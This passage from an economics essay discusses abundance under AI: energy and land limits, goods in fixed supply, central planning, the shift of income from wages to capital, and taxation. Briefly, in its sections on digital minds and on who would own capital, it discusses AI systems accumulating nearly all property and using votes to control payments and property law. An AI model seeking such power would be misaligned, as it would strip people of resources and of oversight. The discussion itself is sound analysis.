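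This ceiling is probably well above what general prosperity would require. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting the new goods and services that cheap production would make possible. A tenfold rise in energy use, to 200 TW, would warm the planet by only about 0.1°C through waste heat.

Solar panels add less heat than power stations, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. If the ground reflects 30 per cent of the light and panels reflect 10 per cent, the extra heat is 20 per cent of the light that falls on the panels. A panel that turns 20 per cent of the light into electricity therefore adds one unit of heat for each unit of electricity, compared with 2.5 units for a nuclear plant with 40 per cent efficiency.

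Panels need land instead. By the figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, covering all of it would supply about 6,000 TW, so 200 TW would take about a thirtieth of the world's land and 1,200 TW a fifth. Farms, forests and towns would compete for much of that space. The same source estimates the minerals for Binder's lightweight design, in millions of tonnes:

| Element | For 100 TW | For 1,000 TW | Known reserves |
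| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 0.19 or less |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 140 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 980 |
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 87,000 |

Reserves are what miners can extract profitably now, so they grow when prices rise. Seawater could supply iodine at a higher cost, and other designs might avoid caesium. The copper limit is harder to dismiss, because these totals cover only the power system, not the buildings and machines that would use the power. The panels last a single year, so the totals also hold only if nearly all the material is recycled.

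### Moving industry into space

Beyond those limits, further growth in energy use would have to happen elsewhere. Nachtrieb and Smith, one of whom works for the rocket company Blue Origin, describe a swarm of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Energy use would have to double about 44 times from its present level to match the Sun's whole output, which would take roughly 200 years at 15 per cent growth a year. Growth still could not continue forever, because an economy that kept doubling would eventually have to reach new stars faster than light can travel.

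The proposal depends on factories that can mine and build in space with little help from Earth, and nobody has built one. It would also do less for people on Earth than the Sun's energy output might suggest, because power beamed down from satellites turns into heat here just as other power does. Chips in orbit could send results back while adding almost no heat to Earth, but houses, food and transport have to be where people live.

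## What would stay scarce, and whether money and prices would still be needed

No matter how cheaply robots built houses, a stretch of coast would have room for only a limited number, and buyers would still compete for the plots.

### Goods that machines cannot multiply

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes distinguished absolute needs, such as food, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people feel only because they want to be superior to others. He expected growth to satisfy absolute needs, perhaps quite soon. He thought it might never satisfy relative needs, because standing out takes more as everyone gets richer.

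A house by the sea fits neither class well. Someone may want one for the swimming, not for status, and still not get one because there aren't enough. The economist Fred Hirsch wrote about this problem in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), where he coined the term "positional good". The term now usually means something people value because others cannot have it too, such as the highest rank. According to Tyssedal's *What is a positional good?* (2025), Hirsch used it more broadly, for any scarce good whose supply can't be increased, or can be increased only slightly, for at least some years without lowering its quality. Tyssedal suggests calling these "fixed supply goods" to keep the two meanings apart.

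Supply can be fixed for different reasons. Robots might copy a Rembrandt perfectly, but they couldn't increase the number he painted. A status symbol no longer confers status once everybody has it. Hirsch also gave the example of an undiscovered tourist destination, which loses its appeal when enough people find it, even if its beach is as beautiful as before.

Attention is limited too. If 10,000 people each watch films for two hours an evening, they watch 20,000 hours in total, whether AI makes ten new films that day or ten million. So even if anyone could have a film made, few people could have a large audience.

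People may also want some services from a human even if a machine does them equally well. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, mention judges, athletes, coaches, poets and therapists. Some people might still earn wages from such work, but machines can't increase the human hours available for it. People can't, on average, receive more hours of one-to-one services such as therapy than they give.

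Automation would still shorten the list of goods in fixed supply. In 1958, the economist Roy Harrod counted mansions that need a large staff among the goods that most people could never have. Robot servants would replace the staff, and only the land would stay scarce.

### A hundred shore plots

Suppose a district has 10,000 households and 100 plots on the shore, and the owner of the shore leases the plots by auction every year. Each household will pay up to a tenth of its income for a plot, and no two households have the same income. The 100 richest households get the plots, and each pays slightly more than the 101st richest would offer. If the 101st household earns £100,000, the rent is about £10,000.

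Machines then raise every income a thousandfold, while the prices of machine-made goods stay the same. The last column assumes that households already have most of the machine-made goods they want and now bid 40 per cent of their income.

| | Before | Incomes 1,000 times higher | Incomes 1,000 times higher, bids of 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income of the household ranked 101st | £100,000 | £100 million | £100 million |
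| Rent for one plot | £10,000 | £10 million | £40 million |
| Total rent | £1 million | £1 billion | £4 billion |
| Households with a plot | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Households without one | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

Suppose a shore has room for only 100 homes, which go to the 100 richest households. If AI labour lets every household buy a thousand times as much food, furniture and travel, the 101st richest will still live inland. Competition for the homes raises rents on the shore, and the extra rent goes to the landowners unless the state taxes land.

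Sharing income equally would change which households get a plot but not how many. The plots would go to the households willing to give up the most for them. A rota would let more households use them, because 100 plots provide 5,200 weeks a year, enough for each household to have one week about every two years. Robots might build an artificial island with 50 more plots. Tyssedal points out that competition for such goods is strictly a zero-sum game, as Hirsch described it, only when supply can't grow at all.

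Hirsch worried more about the effort wasted in competing for scarce goods. If every household works longer hours to outbid the others, the same ones probably still win, and everyone has less free time. He saw the same thing in education, where people study longer to get jobs that once required less schooling. He thought that as growth met basic needs, people would turn to goods that growth couldn't supply, and would end up frustrated.

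The second part of that argument is open to doubt. *Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, accepts that status cannot rise on average, but finds no general reason to expect more status-seeking in richer societies. People may want more status as their incomes rise, but the rising price of status goods may outweigh that tendency. For example, a household facing a £10 million rent may well buy a boat instead.

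### Population growth and digital minds

The shore example keeps the number of households fixed. Keynes's forecast also assumed no important rise in population, and he put the power to control population first among the conditions for reaching abundance. If population grew as fast as output, the average person would be no richer.

The human population alone probably couldn't keep up with a fast-growing economy. Even if it doubled every 25 years, which is faster than world population has ever grown, it would take about 250 years to multiply a thousandfold. An economy that doubled every two years would grow that much in 20 years. Population could catch up later, once physical limits had slowed the economy.

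Digital minds could multiply much faster than people. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the term for machine minds with experiences, desires and the ability to reason and make decisions, whose interests might matter morally as much as a person's. Anyone with enough hardware could copy such a mind. Companies would keep making copies as long as a copy earned more than its chips and power cost, and competition would push wages down towards that cost, which might be too little for a human to live on. The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar result in a 2001 growth model, in which total output grows much faster than before but consumption per mind falls because the number of minds grows faster still.

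People who owned capital could live on its returns. Everyone else would depend on payments, which Shulman and Bostrom argue digital minds could exhaust. Suppose a country divides £1 trillion a year equally among 10 million people, or £100,000 each. If 90 million digital minds gain the same right, the payment falls to £10,000. On the earlier estimate of a million AI agents per gigawatt, running that many minds would take about 90 GW. Dividing the money according to how much good it does wouldn't protect humans, because a sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. The digital minds would also have nine-tenths of the votes, which would let them control payments and property law.

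All this depends on whether AI systems can have interests that matter in themselves. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably built AI could be conscious, but nobody has a reliable test for it. If AI agents are only tools, they have no claim to an income.

If digital minds do have such interests, the main reply is that governments could regulate copying. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would surely limit births, because otherwise a few people could bankrupt any welfare system. They might require parents to post a bond to cover the child's needs, or issue a limited number of birth permits. People who could duplicate themselves might have to share one vote with their copies. If such rules would be fair for humans, they could be fair for digital minds too.

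It would be hard to enforce these rules everywhere, because a country that allowed unlimited copying would gain cheap workers.

The rules would also come too late for minds that already existed. Shulman and Bostrom therefore consider designing digital minds to support human property rights, though they worry about the ethics of engineering someone's consent.

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" suggests a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent, which humans might find almost as good as having everything. This would work only in an economy that had spread well into space. If the resource is energy, and energy use on Earth stops at 1,200 TW, or 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight, the human share is 0.12 TW. Humans use about 20 TW today. For 0.01 per cent to equal 20 TW, the total would have to be 200,000 TW, more than all the sunlight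 that Earth absorbs. Until the economy grew that large, humans would need a much larger share.

### Musk and Bastani on the end of money

Elon Musk told an investment forum in November 2025 that money would eventually stop being relevant if AI and robotics kept improving. He added that electricity and mass would still be limited. If they are, people will still need a way to decide who gets them, which is much of what they use money for now.

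In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), the British writer Aaron Bastani argues that automation, solar power and eventually asteroid mining will push the cost of producing one more unit of most things towards zero. He expects the price system to break down because a market can't easily charge for something that costs nothing to copy. He wants society to share the abundance through free public services.

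Bastani's argument is strongest for software, films and advice. A city might also stop charging for bus rides if running the buses cost almost nothing, as libraries lend books for free. But a low cost per extra unit doesn't make the whole system cheap. The commentator Leon Liao points out in *Why “Post-Capitalism” — and Universal High Income — Are Economic Fantasies* that AI companies still have to pay for chips, data centres and energy, however little each answer costs.

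The argument doesn't apply to the shore plots. If the district abolished rents, 10,000 households would still want 100 plots. Liao expects officials, queues, status or personal connections to determine who gets what once prices are gone. Officials could run a fair lottery or rota, but neither would show which households cared most about the sea.

### Why planners need prices

Economists have argued about whether an economy needs money and prices since the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises attacked socialist planning in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). Mises accepted that money could survive in a socialist state. If the state gave everyone the same coupons for beer, cigars and concerts, people would trade them, and exchange rates would emerge. If people swapped one cigar for five cigarettes, officials who counted a cigar as three cigarettes would be cheating everyone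 who received cigarettes instead of cigars.

His objection was about production. If the state owns every factory and mine, nobody buys or sells machines and raw materials, so they have no market prices. A planner then can't tell whether a bridge should use steel or aluminium, because there is no common measure of the value of each metal's other uses.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that planners could find prices by trial and error. A central board would announce a price for each input, raise it in a shortage and lower it in a surplus. Managers would choose the cheapest way to produce at those prices. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) shifted the argument to local, short-lived knowledge. A shipper knows which steamers have empty space this week, and an estate agent knows which flats are about to come free. Such facts change too fast and are too particular to reach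 a central office as statistics.

Prices pass on the information that others need. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without knowing why. Hayek added that even a single mind with all the information would have to give each scarce resource a number showing its importance. AI planners would need such numbers too.

Suppose an AI planner has 100 tonnes of copper. A batch of house wiring uses 2 tonnes and gives people 10 points of benefit, while a tram uses 5 tonnes and gives 20 points. Wiring yields 5 points per tonne and trams yield 4, so the planner puts all the copper into wiring. One more tonne would add 5 points. That figure acts as a price for copper, because no other use should get any unless it yields more than 5 points per tonne. The planner needs this figure even if there are no coins or shops.

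Working out the 5 is a calculation that computers do well. But the 10 and the 20 depend on how much people want wiring and trams, and the planner has to learn that from people.

### Whether AI could plan an economy

Computing a plan for a whole economy once looked hopeless. In a foreword to Mises's essay, the former Soviet economist Yuri Maltsev recalls a colleague's joke that even computers would need 30,000 years to produce a consistent plan for the coming year. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to help Soviet planners. The authorities balked at the cost, which Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* puts at over a trillion dollars in today's money.

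Computers can now handle much larger problems. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) simulated economies with 150 industries and compared a planner with an ordinary market and an improved one. The planner solved the equation x = Ax + d, in which x is the output of each industry, A is what industries need from one another and d is what final users want. The study measured each system's welfare loss, which combined unmet demand, inequality, pollution and other failures. In five test economies, the average loss was 0.11 for the planner, 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for the improved market.

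But the design favoured the planner, as Fernández Salguero says. The planner used a table of what industries need from one another, and the simulated firms didn't. In a typical run, about 41 per cent of industries had no firm, so the market could hardly supply their products. The program also set the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, and it gave the planner an estimate of demand, with some error added, so the planner didn't have to work out what people wanted. The results show that software can solve a planning problem of this size, but they show little about whether planning works better than markets.

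Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take local knowledge more seriously. They model a company with a headquarters and N local managers, and ask when headquarters should own everything. If only the managers can hold the local knowledge, the managers should own the equipment that depends on it. AI changes this by turning such knowledge into data that headquarters can use. It also raises K, the number of local operations that headquarters can handle at once. Central ownership is then better if:

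λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

Here λ is how many times more productive extra effort becomes under central coordination, and α is the share of a manager's contribution that the manager could achieve alone. In a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.5, λ must exceed about 7.6 if headquarters can handle only 20 cafés, but only about 1.5 if AI lets it handle all 100.

There is some evidence that knowledge can move in this way. Walmart's local managers once knew better than headquarters what each shop should stock, but headquarters now decides this using detailed sales data. Cars now drive themselves, although the philosopher Michael Polanyi thought no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill. Yet Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that much of a chain's know-how in marketing and supply management is at headquarters, and that AI could give it to the local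 owner, who might then leave the chain. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of one company supports conclusions about whole economies.

That doubt seems right, because Walmart plans inside a market. It knows what trucks and warehouses cost because other companies bid for them. Sinclair Davidson argues in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (2024) that planning within a company works only when outside markets supply such prices. A planner that ran the whole economy would have to set prices itself, as Lange proposed. AI could adjust them far faster than a board of officials, so the computing problem is no longer a strong objection to planning.

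Learning what people want is harder. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that machines may never learn preferences perfectly, especially unusual ones. Cosmos Institute goes further, arguing that some preferences don't exist until people can try a product. Before Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, its surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, so even more data about what people said they wanted would not have predicted the Walkman's success.

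An AI planner could also run experiments by putting a new product in a few shops and watching what happened. But if everything in the shops is free, taking something home shows only that a person has some use for it, not whether they would prefer something else made from the same copper. Asking people directly invites exaggeration, since every household that wants a shore plot has a reason to overstate how much it wants one. Fernández Salguero tested a penalty for exaggerated reports and found that lying gave no advantage, but the test covered only one pattern of exaggeration and didn't show that honesty would be the best policy in general.

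The obvious solution is to make people give up one scarce thing to get another. The state could give everyone the same number of points each year to spend on shore weeks, original paintings and time with human therapists, while food and clothes were free. People's spending would show what they cared about. They would probably also trade the points, as Mises expected with his coupons, and the points would then be money.

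## Why income would move from workers to owners of machines

People can bid for a plot of land on the shore only with the income they have. In a market economy, that income comes from work or from property. As machines multiply, the split between the two depends largely on how easily machines can replace workers.

### A hundred times as many machines

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can replace workers with machines. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 2 per cent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only half a per cent more, it is 0.5. A taxi firm has a low elasticity when its cars need drivers, because a second car is little use to a driver who already has one, and a high elasticity when its cars drive themselves.

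If the elasticity σ stays constant and markets are competitive, the split of income changes like this:

new capital share / new labour share = (old capital share / old labour share) × m^((σ − 1)/σ)

Here m is the factor by which capital per worker has grown. Suppose the capital share starts at one third, so the old ratio is 0.5, and capital per worker grows a hundredfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to 0.005 and the capital share to about 0.5 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, the exponent is ½, so the ratio rises to 5 and the capital share to about 83 per cent.

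The same assumptions also give output and wages. Apart from the capital share, the figures are relative to the start.

| After a hundredfold rise in capital per worker | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital share | 0.5% | 33% | 83% |
| Output per worker | 1.5 times | 4.6 times | 16 times |
| Wage | 2.2 times | 4.6 times | 4 times |
| Income from each machine | 0.02% | 4.6% | 40% |

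With an elasticity of 2, workers' share of income falls from 67 to 17 per cent, but their wages quadruple. Wages can therefore rise while workers' share falls, but they are at risk when a machine can do someone's whole job. Growiec and colleagues expect the wage for such a job to match the cost of having a machine do it. If a robot can clean offices for £2 an hour, employers have little reason to pay a cleaner more than that.

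### Piketty's argument, applied to AI

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that, without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or another shock interrupts it. The rich save a larger share of their income, and they earn higher returns because they can hire better managers and have access to more investments. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Stanford economist Philip Trammell and podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

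Their argument about the past depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. If it is below 1, the rich can't raise capital's share of income just by adding more capital, because the return on each machine falls faster than the number of machines grows. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour. Among advanced economies, those with more capital per worker also tend to have smaller capital shares.

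Piketty's evidence for a high elasticity of substitution between capital and labour comes from Britain and France. In the middle of the twentieth century, both had less capital relative to output than before or since. If the elasticity were low, capital's share of income should have risen, but it dipped. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who redid the calculation without housing, adjusted for wear and prices, and found that the capital stock and the capital share moved in opposite directions.

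They seem to have the stronger case. But nearly all the estimates are based on machines that needed people to operate them, so they are weak evidence about robots that don't. Trammell and Patel expect the elasticity to rise above 1 once AI and robots can work without people, and extra capital would then raise the capital share instead of lowering it.

How unequal incomes would become depends on who owns the capital. The usual measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient, is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75.

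People hold very different assets, though. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and about half the wealth of the poorer half of the country is in property, mostly their own homes. A house in Kansas City doesn't help make chips or robots, so company shares should gain more from automation. The wealthiest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of those shares and the bottom half own 1 per cent, from which Trammell and Patel calculate a Gini coefficient of at least 0.9. They suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

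Newer data also show that wealth is concentrated. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that, in the Federal Reserve's latest survey of household finances, the top tenth of households hold nearly three-quarters of American wealth and the bottom half about 2 per cent. This implies a Gini coefficient of at least about 0.77. Trammell and Patel assume that households between the middle and the top tenth hold 6 per cent of publicly traded shares, but the survey puts the figure at 17 per cent, so share ownership looks slightly less concentrated than they assume.

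### Investments closed to small savers

Inequality could keep growing after wages had dwindled if rich families kept earning higher returns on their wealth. Suppose one family has ten times as much wealth as another and earns 7 per cent a year while the other earns 5, and both reinvest everything. After 50 years the richer family has about 26 times as much.

Trammell and Patel think private companies are one reason such a gap could last. Small firms often grow fastest before they sell shares to the public, when only founders, early staff and large investors can own them. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent today. The usual explanation is that more of a firm's value now lies in assets such as unpublished technology, which large investors can pay experts to examine. Small savers offer less for the shares because they can't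 do this. If nearly all wealth belonged to a few people, firms would have even less reason to go public, because the rest of the population would have little money to invest.

Small savers have some indirect access to private firms. Anyone who owns Microsoft shares, for example, owns a little of OpenAI. AI might widen this access by making private firms easier to value or small savings cheaper to pool. Even so, the poor would probably not end up with higher returns than the rich.

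Automation would also remove the main ways people without capital acquire it. Young people now save out of their wages, and a founder with a good idea can become richer than someone who inherited a fortune. If AI did the founders' work, the owners of the AI would collect the gains. A family that spent its capital could not earn it back, so inheritance would matter much more. Trammell and Patel therefore favour a steep, internationally coordinated tax on capital.

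### Why some human work could keep wages high

Growiec and colleagues describe production as Y = F(K, G(H, AI)). Output Y requires physical capital K, such as buildings, chips and robots, and instructions, which come from human thinking H, AI software or both. The long-run split of income depends on how much the software can do alone.

| Scenario | Share paid to people | Share paid to physical capital | Share paid to AI software |
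| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI is only a tool | Stable | Stable | Falls towards 0 after an initial rise |
| AI fully automates some essential tasks | Stable | Stable | Falls towards 0 after a possibly longer rise |
| AI can do every essential task | Falls towards 0 | Rises towards 100% | Falls towards 0, possibly after soaring |

Partial automation leaves workers with a stable share of income because of Baumol's cost disease. When some work becomes much more productive, work that hasn't improved becomes more expensive by comparison. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, but barbers' pay has risen with everyone else's because otherwise few people would become barbers.

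Suppose 100 workers make only shirts and haircuts, each of which takes an hour. Customers always want equal numbers of both, so 50 people make shirts and 50 cut hair. Better machines then let one worker make 99 shirts an hour, so one person makes all the shirts and the other 99 cut hair. An hour's pay now buys 99 shirts instead of one, and haircuts account for 99 per cent of spending. But output has only about doubled, from 50 of each to 99 of each, because haircuts still take an hour.

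The example depends on customers wanting haircuts as much as shirts, however expensive haircuts get. If they were happy to buy more shirts instead, spending would move towards the machine-made product and labour's share would fall. Trammell and Patel make the same point about jobs that seem impossible to automate, such as those in live sport. Labour's share could fall even if machines didn't replace every athlete, as long as people found machine-made entertainment a good substitute and didn't spend most of their growing incomes on the human kind.

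### Why chips and robots earn more than the software

Growiec and colleagues argue that AI software would earn almost nothing in an economy that AI runs, because production needs both software and physical capital, and only the software can be copied almost instantly.

If a country has 1,000 lorries and a program that can drive any of them, it gains nothing from running more than 1,000 copies of the program, but another lorry lets it deliver more goods. Customers bid for the use of lorries. If several companies offer equally good driving programs, competition pushes the price of the software down towards the cost of copying it, so the lorry owners collect the income.

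AI companies could do very well before that point. A new program might be able to drive all the existing lorries at once, and its share of income could rise sharply until lorries ran short. The railways are a rough precedent. Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth railways made possible went to people who bought and sold the goods they carried, and relatively little to the railways' owners or engineers.

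The argument is weaker if one company has a much better program than anyone else. That company could demand a large part of lorry owners' earnings in return for copies, even though each copy costs nothing to make. Growiec and colleagues allow for some market power but assume that payments still roughly follow what each input contributes. Whether the money goes to chip owners or model developers therefore depends heavily on competition between developers. Workers who own shares in neither would lose out in both cases.

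### Whether the capital share would really reach 100 per cent

Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share would reach 100 per cent. Labour's share falls to zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task, or if capital grows without limit. Investors add machines only as long as each one earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. An AI chip might lose 30 per cent of its value a year, mostly because better chips make it obsolete. If investors also wanted 3 per cent for waiting, machines would have to earn 33 per cent a year, however many there already were. If returns fell below that, capital would stop growing, perhaps when its share of income was 70 or 80 per cent.

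In the example with an elasticity of 2, the income from each machine never falls below a third of its starting level. If machines earn 60 per cent of their price a year at the start, they will always earn at least 20 per cent. Since investors need 33 per cent, they stop adding capital per worker once it has grown about 9.5 times, when the capital share is about 61 per cent. If machines lost only 5 per cent of their value a year, investors would need just 8 per cent, and capital would keep growing because machines would always earn more than that.

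Obsolescence is probably a weaker barrier than Albrecht suggests. Chips become obsolete because newer ones do the same work for less money. If the price of a given amount of machine work fell by 25 per cent a year, a machine that would have earned 20 per cent of its original price would, after two years, earn about 36 per cent of the new price, and investors would start building again. If prices stopped falling, machines would hold their value better and investors would accept a lower return. As Albrecht points out, a shortage of land or energy could still stop capital from growing, but much of the income might then go to the owners of land and energy.

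Trammell and Patel also clarified in January 2026 what they mean by full automation. It requires that machines could make every product, or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant. People might still work, and their wages might even be very high. That leaves less to disagree about. If the capital share stopped at 70 per cent, ownership would still matter about twice as much as it does when the share is one third. (Albrecht's other main objection is that a tax on capital could end up lowering wages.)

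### Who would own the capital

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Trammell and Patel's conclusion obviously follows from their premises, but he disputes the premises. Trammell and Patel assume that humans will keep owning the capital and making sensible decisions about it even when AI outthinks them. If AI systems could own property, Mowshowitz expects them to end up with almost all of it, because they would be the best investors. If they couldn't, they would find it hard to do business. He also thinks it isn't safe to assume that anyone would respect existing property claims forever, especially claims to whole galaxies.

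Growiec and colleagues treat this as a separate scenario, in which AI systems that act for themselves own more and more of the machines. Inequality among people might then rise at first and later fall, but a low Gini coefficient would not be reassuring, because the human economy would be a shrinking part of the whole. The objection is strongest for the distant future, since companies have human owners under present law, which would have to change or break down before AI systems could replace them.

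Mowshowitz also doubts that inequality would be bad in itself. He argues that someone with a thousand times today's wealth and no fear of ageing may not care who owns the Andromeda galaxy. According to Mowshowitz, Patel thinks such gaps would be hard to justify even if everybody had $10 million a year. Mowshowitz concedes that the ability of very rich people to turn money into political power is a better reason to worry. On either view, people who own nothing would still need wages. Mowshowitz says that without wages they would die unless they received redistribution or charity, though a very small tax could support them if the economy were rich enough.

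### A simulated economy

In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Leonard Wossnig (2026) tested some of these ideas with a computer model of 2,000 people over 600 periods. In the model, machines' share of tasks rises from 50 to about 95 per cent. People earn different returns on their investments, and the differences tend to persist. Wossnig set the elasticity between workers and machines at 0.6, in line with the historical estimates.

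An elasticity below 1 might seem to protect workers, but it doesn't do so when machines are also taking over tasks. In the basic version of the model, if productivity differences are left aside:

capital income / wages = (I/(1 − I))^(1/σ) × (capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Raising the share of tasks that machines do from 50 to 95 per cent multiplies the ratio of capital income to wages by about 135. A hundredfold rise in capital per worker then divides that ratio by about 22, leaving it about six times as high as it was at the start.

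In the full simulation, labour's share of income starts at about 75 per cent. It settles at about 40 per cent if no new kinds of human work appear, and at about 60 per cent if new tasks roughly make up for those lost. Unemployment can approach half the workforce or stay between 10 and 20 per cent, depending partly on what proportion of displaced workers lose their jobs instead of taking lower pay. Wossnig chose that proportion, so these figures are possibilities rather than forecasts.

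The simulation supports Trammell and Patel's emphasis on unequal returns. Without redistribution, the outcome depends on how widely investment returns vary between people:

| Typical spread of returns | Wealth Gini | Share held by the richest 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 percentage points | 0.44 | 12% |
| 5 percentage points | 0.63 | 24% |
| 7 percentage points | 0.75 | 39% |

Concentration levels off in all three cases. That isn't strong evidence against an endless rise, because in the model poorer newcomers replace the people who die each period, and workers keep buying shares out of their wages. Trammell and Patel expect both of these forces to weaken when wages disappear and families learn to preserve their fortunes.

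Wossnig also differs from Growiec and colleagues on software. In a version of the model that separates AI from robots, the owners of AI models collect about 13 per cent of output indefinitely, assuming they can take a quarter of the value added in mental work as rent. If their pricing power grew and AI took over more of total output, they could collect nearly half. Wossnig notes that the leading AI companies were still losing money at the time of writing, so rents on this scale were speculative.

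### What American pay figures can show

American workers' share of income is already at a record low. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, the total that everyone in the country earns from production. 2026 is likely to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half of that total.

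A separate official measure of labour's share, covering businesses outside farming, peaked at 66.2 per cent in 1960 and had fallen to 53.7 per cent by the first quarter of 2026, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports a further fall to 52.8 per cent the next quarter. The 52.8 and 49.6 per cent figures come from different measures, so the gap between them does not mean that workers lost three points in a single quarter.

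These figures show that income is moving towards owners because profits have grown much faster than pay. They don't show that pay is falling or that AI is responsible. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in a November 2026 speech that workers' share of income began to fall in 2001, long before today's AI, although the fall has been particularly steep over the past year. EconoTimes reports that Barr listed three explanations from research: technology that reduces demand for workers, industries with fewer and larger companies, and weaker bargaining power. Changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital explain only part of the fall.

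Phillips quotes a JPMorgan economist who finds that returns on capital outside finance are above their historical norm and moved to a higher level around the pandemic. If companies had merely accumulated more machines of the old kind, each machine should be earning less, so something else must be raising profits. The timing fits market power or weak bargaining by workers at least as well as AI.

Productivity growth is also unremarkable so far. American productivity rose 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average of about 2.3 per cent a year between 1930 and 2007. If machines were replacing workers across the economy, growth should be well above that average, because companies would be producing as much or more with fewer hours of human work. A sharp rise in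 productivity together with a further fall in the pay share would be much better evidence that automation was reducing that share.

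## Taxes that still raise revenue when wages do not

Rich countries rely mainly on taxes on work, so a fall in labour's share of income would shrink government revenue just as more people needed support. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood work out which taxes could replace taxes on work, and divide the future into two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work but people still consume most of the output. In the second, AI systems also use a growing share of output for purposes other than human consumption. They recommend taxing mainly consumption in the first stage and AI capital in the second.

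### How much a wage tax can raise

There is a limit to what a wage tax can raise, because people work less as the rate goes up. Korinek and Lockwood assume that hours worked are proportional to (1 − t)^e, where t is the tax rate and e is the elasticity of labour supply. If e is 0.5, a 1 per cent cut in take-home pay makes people work about half a per cent less. The amount of capital stays fixed, and capital earns a share a of output. Revenue is then proportional to:

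t × (1 − a) × (1 − t)^(e(1 − a))

The exponent contains 1 − a because lost hours reduce output less when labour contributes less to it. Revenue peaks when t = 1/(1 + e(1 − a)), and at that rate the government collects:

maximum revenue / output = (1 − a)/(1 + e(1 − a))

With e at 0.5, the results are:

| Capital share | Rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
| --- | --- | --- |
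| One third | 75% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 83% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 95% | About 10% |

American governments now collect about 25 per cent of output in taxes of all kinds. On these assumptions, even the wage tax that raises the most revenue would raise less than that once the capital share passed about 71 per cent. A government would struggle well before then, because tax rates near the revenue-maximising level discourage a lot of work for very little extra revenue.

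The formula gives the most a wage tax could raise as a share of output. If output grew tenfold while the capital share rose from one third to 0.9, that maximum would nearly double in money terms. This revenue might pay for today's public services, but it would give people without wages only a small part of the growth.

### Taxing what people spend

Anyone who spends money pays a consumption tax, whether the money comes from wages, dividends or savings. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax at rate c has the same effect as taxing both wages and existing wealth at c/(1 + c). A 25 per cent consumption tax is therefore equivalent to a 20 per cent tax on both. A worker who earns £100 can buy £80 of goods and pays £20 in tax. Someone who has never worked but owns £1 million of shares can buy £800,000 of goods with them.

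A consumption tax doesn't reduce the reward for saving. If the tax takes £20 of every £100 spent and investments earn 10 per cent a year, £100 buys £80 of goods today or £88 of goods next year, so waiting still brings 10 per cent more. A 50 per cent tax on investment income would cut that reward to 5 per cent, and people would probably save less and finance fewer machines. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a government that taxes the normal return on capital can always make some people better off and nobody worse off by replacing that tax with a higher consumption tax and adjusting the wage tax so that work pays as well as before. However, an unexpected rise in the consumption tax is a hidden levy on existing savings.

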